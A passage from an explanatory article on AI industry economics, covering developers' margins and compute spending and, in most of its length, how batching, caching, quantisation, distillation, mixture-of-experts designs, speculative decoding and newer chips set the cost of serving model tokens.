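More generally, a company that uses a share s of its compute for research and earns a gross margin G on the rest covers its compute bill when s is below G. This is because it spends a fraction 1 – s of the bill on serving, and each dollar of serving compute brings in 1/(1 – G) dollars of revenue. At OpenAI in 2025, going by its Microsoft bill, s was 64% and G was 54%, so sales didn't cover compute. At Anthropic in the first half of 2026, s was somewhat above two thirds and G was above 80%, so sales covered compute.

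Patel's objection to the settled picture is that m depends on g. A developer can charge a high margin only while its model is better than the alternatives, which requires continued progress. If spending levels off and everyone's progress slows, cheaper models catch up and m falls. At an m of 1.2, a company with $50 billion of development costs would earn $10 billion a year instead of $50 billion. At 0.9, it would lose $5 billion.

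Amodei answered that a few companies don't usually compete away all their profits. He pointed to cloud computing, which has three or four large suppliers, high entry costs and moderate profits, and said that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do. Patel replied that few technologies spread as fast as improvements in AI methods. This disagreement is hard to settle with current evidence because no frontier developer has yet kept its spending constant for long enough to see what happens to its margins.

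In the 2025 interview, Amodei also described a worse outcome, in which models could stop improving before spending levels off. The developer would then lose most of what it spent on its last model, and the business would return to its earlier size. In his example, the one-off loss would be up to $10 billion, more than the combined profits from all the earlier models.

### Can growth justify the losses?

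Sevilla and colleagues don't think the GPT-5 result is necessarily a reason for alarm. They note that investors often accept early losses from fast-growing companies such as Uber, which built up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. They also expect research on GPT-5 to help with later models and list ways for OpenAI to earn more, such as advertising, which could bring in $2–15 billion a year without any new users.

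OpenAI is losing money much faster than Uber did. Its adjusted losses came to $21 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026 alone. The growth argument also works only if m is above 1 or heading there. When m is below 1, a bigger model means a bigger loss, and levelling off doesn't help. OpenAI's rising gross margin is a good sign for m, and Anthropic's results show that a frontier developer can get m well above 1, at least for a while.

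OpenAI's adjusted costs rose 24% between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while its revenue rose 49%. If both kept growing at those rates, revenue would catch up with costs in a little over four quarters, at about $50 billion a quarter. OpenAI may not be able to sustain those rates, because that would be around five times its current sales and Dina reports that aggressive price cuts were one reason for the recent growth.

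A single year's profit can also be misleading, because developers have to order compute far ahead of demand. In Amodei's $100 billion example, each dollar of compute used to serve customers brings in $3 of revenue. If customers need only $30 billion of compute, revenue is $90 billion, and the company loses $10 billion but has $70 billion of compute left for research. If they need $60 billion, the company makes a profit of $80 billion but has only $40 billion of compute left for research. In his view, a developer makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it.

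Anthropic's second quarter fits that description. The company's revenue more than doubled in three months, and it made an operating profit two years earlier than it had told investors it would. In the next quarter, it bought extra compute at short notice and paid more for it.

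## What does it cost to produce one more token?

The short-term compute that Anthropic bought in the third quarter of 2026 made every token it served on those chips more expensive, because chip time accounts for most of the cost of producing a token. That cost is the marginal cost, c, in the formula AC = F/Q + c, and it depends on how many tokens a chip can produce in an hour.

### Reading and writing

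A request goes through two stages. In prefill, the chips process all the tokens in the prompt, including the question and any attached documents, in parallel. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

As the chips process each token, they compute a set of numbers that the model will need whenever it writes a later one. They keep these numbers in memory, in a store called the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), so that they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. The cache grows as the conversation gets longer.

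To generate one token, a chip has to load the model's weights and the conversation's KV cache from memory, then do the arithmetic. Loading is the slow part. Nvidia's H100 chip can do up to 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second but load only 3.3 trillion bytes. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, and each token takes two operations per weight. Loading the weights takes about 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds, so a chip serving one user spends over 99% of its time loading data from memory.

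When the chip reads a 2,000-token prompt, it loads the weights once and does 140 milliseconds of arithmetic with them, so it is busy nearly all the time.

### Sharing the weights between users

Companies that serve models avoid most of the waste by batching, which means writing the next token for many users at once. The chip loads the weights once and uses them for everybody in the batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model on one chip with short conversations:

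time per token = the larger of (size of the weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × number of weights × users ÷ arithmetic speed)

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip loads data from memory. The table applies the formula to the 70-billion-weight model on an H100 that costs $2 an hour.

| Users in the batch | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total | Cost per million tokens |
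|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 47 | $11.80 |
| 10 | 47 | 470 | $1.18 |
| 100 | 47 | 4,700 | $0.12 |
| 300 | 47 | 14,100 | $0.04 |
| 600 | 24 | 14,300 | $0.04 |

Up to about 300 users, adding another user costs nothing extra and doesn't slow anyone's answer. Past that point, the arithmetic takes longer than the loading, so a bigger batch slows everyone's answer without lowering the cost per token.

In real services, the cost is well above $0.04. The KV caches of 300 users would not fit in the 10 gigabytes that this model leaves free on the chip, and larger models have to run across many chips that exchange results. Erdil estimates that, at practical speeds, chips use three to five times less of their arithmetic capacity when writing tokens than when reading them. Prices show a similar gap. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on Claude Fable 5.2, and Rolfes (2026), in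 *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, found ratios of five or six for several models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Batching matters even more for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for any one token. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion at a time. But different users' tokens need different weights, so a large batch has to load nearly all of them. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) concludes that such models need significantly more users to reach the same economy of scale. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* covers a newer DeepSeek model on a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips. A million tokens cost $0.057 with about 9,900 requests in progress, and $0.99 with 41 requests, each running faster. A company with few customers can therefore have a much higher marginal cost than a large rival,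 even with the same model and chips.

### Long conversations

Batching can't spread the cost of the KV cache, because each conversation has its own. In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 kilobytes for every token in the conversation, so at 100,000 tokens the chips have to load 36 gigabytes to write each new token. At $2 an hour for an H100, that loading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens, unless the model can write several tokens per load. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes a token, which reduces the cost to about $1.

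If a customer sends the same document or conversation again, the company can also save money by reusing cached results and skipping most of the reading. This matters most for AI agents, which typically send their whole history back to the model at every step. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a test that replays real coding sessions. The median request contains 140,000 tokens, and in principle 99.2% of those could come from a cache. In autumn 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* listed $0.001 to $0.03 per million tokens for several open-weight models in this test. Nearly all of those tokens are input the model has seen before, so the figures are a poor guide to the cost of writing.

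### DeepSeek's figures

The cost of a token follows from the price of the hardware and the rate at which it works:

cost per million tokens = hourly price of the hardware ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation) × 1,000,000

Few companies publish the numbers this needs. DeepSeek did so in early 2025 for its V3 and R1 models, in DeepSeek's *Day 6*, which covers 24 hours at the end of February. It used servers with eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each chip. A server wrote about 14,800 tokens a second or read about 73,700. The cost of writing was therefore:

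$16 ÷ (14,800 × 3,600 × 1) × 1,000,000 = $0.30 per million tokens

The same calculation for input tokens gives $0.06, a fifth as much. The input speed used here includes cached tokens, which were 56.3% of all input.

Utilisation is 1 here because 14,800 is already an average for servers in real use, including any slack. The day's totals confirm this. DeepSeek's models wrote 168 billion tokens and read 608 billion. At these two costs, that comes to about $87,000, compared with DeepSeek's own total of $87,072 for an average of 226.75 servers.

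The model has to read a customer's prompt before it can answer, so the $0.30 understates what an answer costs. Dividing the total cost by the tokens written gives about $0.52 per million.

DeepSeek also calculated what it would have earned if it had charged everyone R1's prices, which were $2.19 per million tokens for output, $0.55 for new input and $0.14 for cached input. Revenue would have been $562,027, or 545% more than the cost, for a gross margin of about 85%.

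DeepSeek said its actual revenue was much lower because it charged less for V3 than for R1, offered its website and app for free, and cut prices at night. It didn't publish the figure. The service needed only 15% of the theoretical revenue to cover its chip rent, so it may still have made money, but the rent excludes research and staff costs.

Engineers outside DeepSeek have come close to its speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second on each eight-chip server, at a cost of about $0.20 per million output tokens. That is cheaper than DeepSeek's average, as expected, since the test used uniform 2,000-token prompts and served no real customers.

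### A 2026 measurement

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an independent benchmark of the speed and cost of serving open-weight models on different chips. In February 2026, *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan 2026) put the cost of running R1 on Nvidia's B200 chips at about $0.56 per million output tokens. That is more than DeepSeek's $0.30, but each user received 50 tokens a second, compared with 20–22 from DeepSeek.

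By June the cost was lower even for DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion weights, more than twice as many as R1. The Context's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) reports a SemiAnalysis figure of $0.156 per million output tokens, again at 50 tokens a second for each user, on racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens, answers of about 1,000, and a technique for predicting several tokens at a time.

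### Speed for each user against total output

These costs all assume a particular speed, and a company can choose a different one. It can generate answers faster by splitting the model across more chips, so that each chip has fewer weights to load. But the chips then have to exchange results several times in each layer, and every exchange adds a delay of some microseconds. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, a 70-billion-weight language model reaches its top speed of 234 tokens a second on 26 H100s. With more chips, the added delays would outweigh the time saved on loading weights.

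At high speeds, the delay between chips matters more than memory bandwidth, at least in short conversations. Erdil gives the example of Groq, which designs chips for fast inference. Its chips can load data about 24 times as fast as an H100, but its service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest service running on Nvidia chips.

Very fast service also requires small batches, because the amount of data that chips exchange grows with the number of users. Fewer users then share the cost of the same chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* shows how quickly the cost climbs on GB300 chips, which it prices at $2.31 an hour:

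| Tokens a second for each user | Requests in progress at once | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | about 690 | $0.052 |
| 167 | about 181 | $0.135 |
| 240 | about 23 | $0.667 |

Making answers two and a half times as fast raised the cost almost thirteenfold. (These costs are averages over input and output tokens together, so they are not comparable with DeepSeek's $0.30 for output alone.)

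Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 offered about 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price. Patel and colleagues argue that smaller batches are enough to explain this, without the new hardware that some users suspected. In their tests on B200 chips, raising R1's speed from 50 to 125 tokens a second increased the cost of output from $0.56 to about $4 per million tokens, roughly sevenfold. Opus is a different model, so the similarity to Anthropic's pricing is only suggestive.

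Erdil's model reproduces many of the speeds and prices that providers offered, without being fitted to them. One clear mismatch was Llama 3 70B, which the leading provider served faster than the basic version of Erdil's model allowed at that price. Erdil concludes that the provider must have used a method such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check. To explain the speeds that providers chose, Erdil had to assume that the value of a token to customers rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so that a token delivered twice as fast is worth about eight times as much.

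### Idle chips

Benchmarks measure chips that are fully busy. Patel and colleagues note that their estimates of what providers pay leave out downtime and underuse, and real demand rises and falls through the day. A company pays for its chips during quiet hours too, which raises the cost of the tokens it does sell. This is what utilisation measures in the formula. Applied to the $0.156 figure for DeepSeek V4, it gives:

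| Utilisation | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0.16 |
| 50% | $0.31 |
| 25% | $0.62 |
| 10% | $1.56 |

DeepSeek avoided some of this cost by using spare servers for research and training at night. The number serving customers peaked at 278 and averaged 226.75. If all 278 had served customers around the clock, DeepSeek would have spent about $107,000 that day, and the cost per million output tokens would have risen from $0.52 to $0.64. A company that only serves models has no research to run on its spare servers, so it has to find other customers for them or accept the higher cost.

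The cost of one more token also depends on utilisation. If a company has already paid for chips that are sitting idle, an extra token costs it little more than electricity. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) uses a middle estimate of 0.0005 watt-hours per token and an industrial price of about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which gives 3.5 cents per million tokens. Its energy range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours gives 0.7 to 14 cents. DeepSeek was probably near the low end. If each of its chips drew 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, as in the earlier training example, electricity cost about 1.5 cents per million tokens written.

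When every chip is busy, the company has to rent more hardware or turn other work away, so an extra million tokens costs the full $0.30 or more. A discounted price for a quiet night only has to cover the electricity, but prices for the coming year have to cover the chips as well.

### Low compared with what?

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, which cost it $0.30 to generate, or $0.52 including the cost of processing the input. The gap between price and cost is harder to measure for frontier models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish their costs per token. Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, estimates that a frontier model costs $6–8 per million output tokens to serve. Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, so its gross margin would be about 70%. Anthropic's margin in the first half of 2026 was above 80%, which suggests a cost below $5 if the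 margin were the same on every kind of token and customers paid list price.

Even $5 is more than thirty times the benchmark figure for DeepSeek V4. Closed frontier models may be larger, and their customers often send very long conversations, both of which raise the cost. The benchmark also leaves out idle time. These differences could explain much of the gap, but nobody outside the companies can check how much.

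Marginal cost is also low compared with development cost, at least at modest volumes. At DeepSeek's rate of $87,072 a day, $1 billion would pay for more than 31 years of service. But serving costs grow with volume, and at $7 per million output tokens they would reach $1 billion after about 143 trillion tokens.

Producing one more token is expensive compared with delivering one more copy of ordinary software. A million tokens of text takes up three or four megabytes, and sending a customer a stored copy costs almost nothing. But a model has to compute each new answer, which takes chip time that the company can't use for anyone else. If DeepSeek's traffic doubled, it would need close to twice as many servers, while a software company's costs would barely change if its downloads doubled. This is why OpenAI's cost of revenue could be more than half of its sales in 2025 even though a typical answer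 cost a small fraction of a dollar.

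## How do smaller models, compression and better serving make tokens cheaper?

If DeepSeek's traffic doubled, it would need close to twice as many servers unless it could get more tokens out of each one. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues distinguish two broad ways to do that in an early post on inference prices. Engineers can reduce the number of weights the model uses for each token, or they can reduce the hardware time each weight takes.

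How much a method saves depends on whether memory or arithmetic limits the chip's speed. A chip serving a few users spends nearly all its time loading weights from memory, while one serving several hundred spends most of it on arithmetic. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) points out that speeding up one of these steps does nothing when the other is the bottleneck. This explains many of the conflicting results below.

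### Quantisation

Developers usually store each of a model's weights in 16 bits, or two bytes. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits. For a model with 70 billion weights, the memory needed is:

- 16 bits: 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes
- 8 bits: 70 billion × 1 byte = 70 gigabytes
- 4 bits: 70 billion × half a byte = 35 gigabytes

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 16-bit version needs two chips. The 8-bit version fits on one but leaves only 10 gigabytes for KV caches, while the 4-bit version leaves 45.

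*Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects public measurements for models with 9 to 20 billion weights. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B took up 28 GB with 16-bit weights, 16 GB with 8-bit weights and about 10 GB with 4-bit weights. With one user on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, the 4-bit version generated text 2.12 times as fast as the 16-bit one. The speedup was less than fourfold because the chip still has to convert the rounded weights back and read the KV cache.

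The speedup from 4-bit weights almost vanished with 256 requests at once, when Google's Gemma 3 12B ran only 2% faster on an H100. The usual 4-bit formats shrink the stored weights, but the chip converts them back to 16 bits before multiplying, so the arithmetic is no faster.

A busy service saves more if the arithmetic also uses fewer bits. The H100 calculates twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, so Kadvani and colleagues expected 8-bit models to stay faster under heavy load, but they found no test of this in their size range. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, supplies one for three other open-weight models, at full load on H100s that cost $6.98 an hour each:

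| Model | Weights in total | Weights used per token | Cost per million output tokens, 16-bit | Cost, 8-bit | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.31 | $0.24 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | $0.36 | $0.21 | 74% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (two chips) | 47 billion | 13 billion | $0.87 | $0.52 | 69% |

When Patil repeated the tests on A100s, which have no circuits for this 8-bit format, Llama's gain became a loss, but the other two designs still gained.

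Rounding to 8 bits lowers quality only slightly. In the measurements that Kadvani and colleagues collected, 8-bit models scored within 0.8 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ordinary 4-bit models lost 0.4 to 1.4 points on MMLU and up to about 4 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Many of the differences are too small to distinguish from sampling error. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 – p)/n), which is about 3.9 points on a coding test with 164 problems. Changes on that test ranged from –3 to +6 points, so we can't use them to tell good formats from bad ones.

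Formats that also do the arithmetic in 4 bits tend to lose more accuracy. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B kept more than 99% of its average score at 8 bits but 94–96% in Nvidia's 4-bit format. The loss can be larger on hard reasoning. *ResServe* (2026) describes a correction for 4-bit rounding errors that raised accuracy on two sets of competition maths problems by about 50% and 33%, which suggests the uncorrected models had lost a good deal of accuracy. The correction made requests 7–9% slower.

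*ResServe* also warns that a quantised model may write longer answers. If tokens become 20% cheaper but answers grow by 25%, each answer costs the same as before.

### Pruning

Pruning removes the weights that contribute least to a model's output, and developers usually retrain the rest. They can remove whole layers or channels, which leaves a smaller model that any chip can run faster, or set individual weights to zero. Zeroing individual weights preserves more of the model's ability but saves much less time. Singh and colleagues note that a model with 90% of its weights at zero runs no faster on a chip that can't skip the zeros efficiently.

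Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested whether pruning beats training a smaller model. They trained a model with the Llama 3.1 8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, removed half its weights by several methods, and retrained it on another 50 billion tokens. They then trained models of the same reduced shape from scratch, on either 50 billion or all 250 billion tokens.

| Method of removing half the weights | Pruned model | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
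|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Individual weights (best result) | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

The figures are average accuracy on eight benchmarks. Pruning works well for a developer that already has the larger model and has little compute to spare. A developer that also has to pay for the larger model can do as well or better by training the small one directly, at least when pruning removes whole layers. The most accurate pruned models have zeros scattered among their weights, so they gain little speed on ordinary chips.

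### Distillation

Developers also use distillation, which rivals use to copy leading models, to make cheap versions of their own models. A small model, called the student, learns from a larger one, called the teacher. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek made small versions of R1 by training smaller models on selected R1 answers. Alibaba added a stage for Qwen3 in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each token.

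*STAR-OPD* (2026) reports results on one narrow task, extracting opinions from customer reviews. A student model with 4 billion weights processed reviews 2.18 times as fast as its 32-billion-weight teacher and nearly matched its accuracy. Preparing the teacher for the task and then training the student took about 152 A100-hours, or roughly $300 at $2 an hour. Even a modest volume of reviews would recover that cost, but the student is only known to perform well on this task.

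Distillation saves less when the developer has to create the teacher first. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation beats ordinary training when a teacher already exists or will train many students, up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. If a new teacher would train only one student, training the small model directly is better. Published savings can omit the cost of preparing the teacher, as the survey notes of Qwen3's favourable comparison with another training method.

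### Training longer to serve more cheaply

A developer training a small model directly must also decide how long to train it. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that, for a fixed training budget, a model does best with about 20 tokens of training text per weight. That rule ignores the cost of serving the model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, a 2023 paper, included that cost and concluded that developers expecting heavy use should train smaller models on more text. In terms of the cost formula, they should choose the model size that minimises F + cQ.

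The trade-off follows from a standard formula for how badly a model predicts text. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, write it as:

L = aN^(–α) + bD^(–β)

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Suppose α and β are both one third and the two terms start out equal. Halving N multiplies the first term by 1.26. To keep L the same, the second term has to fall to 0.74 of its original value, which takes about 2.5 times as many training tokens. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the smaller model takes 23% more compute to train but only half as much to serve.

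If the full-size model costs $100 million to train and $2 per million tokens to serve, the total costs are:

| Model size | Training text | Training cost | Serving cost per million tokens | Total for 10 trillion tokens | Total for 100 trillion | Total for 1 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1× | $100 million | $2.00 | **$120 million** | $300 million | $2.1 billion |
| Half | 2.5× | $123 million | $1.00 | $133 million | **$223 million** | $1.12 billion |
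| Quarter | 14× | $356 million | $0.50 | $361 million | $406 million | **$856 million** |

Each size is cheapest at one of the three volumes. The half-size model becomes cheaper than the full-size one at about 23 trillion tokens, and the quarter-size model becomes the cheapest at about 470 trillion. A model one eighth of the size could never match the original, because the first term of its L alone would equal the original's total L.

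The developer has to choose before it knows Q. If it trains the quarter-size model expecting to sell a quadrillion tokens, but sells only 100 trillion because a rival takes its customers, it spends $183 million more than it would have with the half-size model. Short service lives therefore weaken the case for very long training.

In practice, developers now train models for much longer. Xiao and colleagues report that Meta trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. For the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, that is about 1,900 tokens per weight, nearly a hundred times the ratio given by the Chinchilla rule.

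### The densing law

Longer training is one reason why small models have improved so quickly. Xiao and colleagues tried to measure the improvement with what they call capability density:

density = weights a reference model would need for the same score ÷ weights the model actually has

The researchers trained a family of small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million weights, and fitted the formula for L to them. They used somewhat larger models to link L to benchmark scores. This let them estimate how large a reference model would have to be to match any given score. If a model with 3 billion weights scores as well as a reference model with 9 billion would, its density is 3.

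They applied this to 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The highest density on record doubled about every 3.3 months. The later journal version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of weights needed for a given score falls about elevenfold a year. For example, MiniCPM-1, with 2.4 billion weights, matched the 7-billion-weight Mistral 7B about four months after its release.

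The trend describes the best models at each date, so a typical model improves more slowly. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers tune their models to benchmarks and that test questions leak into training text, both of which inflate density. The method also extrapolates from a curve fitted to very small models to models many times larger. It counts weights rather than computation, so a small model that reasons at length before answering looks efficient even when its answers are expensive.

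Compression doesn't explain the trend. Among the pruned and distilled models the researchers checked, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the model it came from. They suspect that developers trained the others too little after shrinking them.

The densing law also seems to fail for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models with 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure, such as the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, the estimated improvement of newer models over older ones of the same size was about a tenth of what the law predicts, and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li argues that a model can learn to reason more efficiently but has to store each arbitrary fact somewhere in its weights. A small model can therefore match an older, larger one at maths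 and still know much less. A product can make up for this by looking facts up, which adds tokens to the prompt.

### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into groups of weights called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Li found that a model's total number of weights predicts its factual knowledge better than the number active for each token, so a mixture-of-experts model can hold a lot of knowledge without using every weight for every token.

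Mixture-of-experts models save less than their number of active weights suggests. In Patil's tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B used less than half as many weights per token as Llama 3.1 8B, but it cost 17% more per token at 16 bits and only 12% less at 8 bits. Patil attributes this to the work of routing tokens and the memory that all 30 billion weights take up. Among open-weight models, Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models perform best for the money at moderate and high prices, while ordinary models do so at low prices. They caution that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had other advantages.

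The main drawback of the mixture-of-experts design is the memory it needs. Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up 61 gigabytes at 16 bits, although it uses only a tenth of its weights for each token. Developers can shrink such a model by deleting the least useful experts. *REAP the Experts* (2025) reports that removing a quarter of the experts lowered average accuracy by 0.1% in maths and 0.16% in coding.

Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, tried the same method on five tasks from the web-hosting company Hostinger, with 2,000 examples of each. With a quarter of its experts removed, the Qwen model kept its full score on classification and similar tasks, and 94% of its score on writing tasks. With half removed, it kept 99% on classification and similar tasks, and 70% on writing tasks. Most of the losses on marketing emails came from broken formatting, such as invalid code, and from answers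 that never ended. Academic benchmarks rarely test for these faults.

Removing experts frees memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because the router still picks the same number of experts for each token. It helps most when a company is short of memory for weights and KV caches.

### Cheaper attention

The KV cache holds numbers computed by attention, the part of the model that relates each new token to earlier ones. In the original design, each layer has many parallel attention heads, and each head stores its own numbers for every token. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of these numbers.

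Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, but only 8 sets of stored numbers per layer. Each set holds a key and a value of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number:

2 × 128 × 8 sets × 32 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 131 kilobytes per token

If each attention head in Llama 3.1 8B had its own keys and values, the cache would take 524 kilobytes per token. Sharing them between heads reduces the cache for a 100,000-token conversation from 52 gigabytes to 13. DeepSeek-V3 is a far larger model, but it compresses the keys and values further and needs less than half as much space per token as Llama 3.1 8B.

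Some newer designs replace part of the attention. Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the other model that Rasymas and Kvedaras tested, mixes attention with layers that keep a running summary of fixed size, so its memory use grows more slowly as the conversation gets longer. It is hard to tell how much these changes reduce quality, because models with different kinds of attention usually also differ in training data and size.

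### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. Because it checks the tokens in parallel, it loads its weights once for several tokens instead of once for each.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several versions in vLLM, a widely used serving program. In one test, a 1-billion-weight model drafted for Llama 3 70B. Each draft token took about 12.5% as long as a pass of the large model, which accepted 75% of the drafts on maths problems. With three drafts at a time, a round takes 1 + 3 × 0.125 = 1.375 times as long as an ordinary pass and produces an average of 1 + 3 × 0.75 = 3.25 tokens. This makes writing about 2.4 times as fast, before other delays. When an 8-billion-weight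 model did the drafting, each draft token took about 37.5% as long as a pass, and the same calculation gives only 1.6 times.

The gain shrinks as more users share the chip, because rejected drafts waste arithmetic. For Llama 3.1 8B, with extra layers attached to the model to do the drafting, Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.73 times with one request and 1.21 times with 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports a speedup of more than 2.5 times for one request from a coding agent, but a slowdown once the server handled more than 32 at a time. *JS²* (2026) also reports that the technique eventually slows the server down under heavy load, and does so sooner on weaker chips.

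In theory, speculative decoding does not reduce quality, because the large model determines every token in the output. Liu and colleagues found slightly different answer lengths with speculative decoding, but lengths also varied without it when they changed the number of requests. They attributed the variation to small rounding differences in the chip.

### Reusing prompts and separating reading from writing

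Speculative decoding generates output faster, and reusing stored prompts reduces the amount of input a model has to process. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis replays, a model that reused everything it could would have to process only about 1,100 new tokens of a typical 140,000-token request.

The saving depends on how much text repeats. When Patil tested prompts of random tokens, which shared no text, the cache saved nothing. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that reuse can change the wording of an answer. The caches also take up space. A conversation of 140,000 tokens needs 8.4 gigabytes at DeepSeek's 60 kilobytes per token. Companies often move the caches from the chip to cheaper memory or disks. Patil notes that AI companies pass on much of the saving, charging roughly a tenth of the normal price for cached input.

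Large services also use separate machines for processing prompts and generating answers. On a shared machine, a long prompt can delay other users' answers. Separate machines let the company choose a different batch size, and even a different chip, for each stage, but the company then has to send the KV cache between machines.

At the speeds DeepSeek published, about 131 of its 227 servers were writing responses on average, and about 95 were reading prompts. If customers began to send longer prompts, DeepSeek would have to move servers from writing to reading. A company with only a few servers can't match this split to demand as closely, so some of its machines would sit idle. The LMSYS test that came close to DeepSeek's speeds also separated the two stages, but it didn't measure how much of the speed came from separating them.

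### Newer chips

A new chip rarely improves everything by the same factor. Nvidia's A100 can load 2 trillion bytes from memory and do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H100 can load 3.3 trillion bytes and do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations, or 2,000 trillion in 8 bits. A service limited by memory speed would run about 1.7 times as fast on the H100, while one limited by arithmetic would run about 3 times as fast, or 6 times if it also moved from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. These estimates use the manufacturer's peak figures, and the H100 also costs more to rent.

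Independent benchmarks test real models, but they often change several things at once. The cost per million output tokens that SemiAnalysis measured fell 3.6-fold between its February test of R1 on B200 chips and its June test of DeepSeek V4 on newer GB300 chips. The June test also used a newer model and predicted several tokens at once, so the chips account for only part of the fall.

Software alone can make a difference of similar size. Kadvani and colleagues cite a test on a single H100 in which vLLM produced 2.93 times as many tokens per second as SGLang, a rival serving program, with both on default settings. A vendor can therefore make its new chip look much better than it is by comparing it, running tuned software, with an old chip running default software.

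Over several chip generations, computing power per dollar improves more slowly and steadily. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that it doubles every 2.1 years. This means the cost of a given amount of computation falls by about 28% a year, the same rate that Cottier and colleagues used for the depreciation of AI chips.

### One model, several methods

A company might hope to multiply the savings by combining these methods. The table leaves out KV caches and applies the simple formula for time per token to the earlier 70-billion-weight model, running on H100s that rent for $2 an hour. The speculative decoding row uses the figures for Llama 3 70B above.

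| Version | Chips | Cost per million tokens, 10 users | Cost, 300 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights and arithmetic | 2 | $2.36 | $0.08 |
| 8-bit weights and arithmetic | 1 | $1.18 | $0.04 |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 1 | $0.59 | $0.08 |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic, speculative decoding | 1 | $0.25 | $0.10 |

With 10 users, the savings multiply. The chips spend their time loading weights, so 4-bit storage cuts the cost fourfold, and speculative decoding cuts it by a further factor of 2.4. With 300 users, the plain 8-bit version is the cheapest, and the same two methods make the service more expensive than the 16-bit version. Arithmetic is now the limit. 4-bit storage doesn't reduce it, and speculative decoding increases it by 23% because the large model checks four tokens for every 3.25 it keeps.

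Longer conversations change the ranking again. If each user's KV cache takes up 0.2 gigabytes, the 8-bit version has room for 50 users on its chip and the 4-bit version has room for 225. Reading a full memory takes 24 milliseconds, so the 8-bit version costs about $0.27 per million tokens. The 4-bit version spends 32 milliseconds on arithmetic but serves more users in that time, so it costs $0.08. 4-bit compression saved nothing with short conversations, but here it cuts the cost by about 70% because memory capacity, not memory speed, is the limit.

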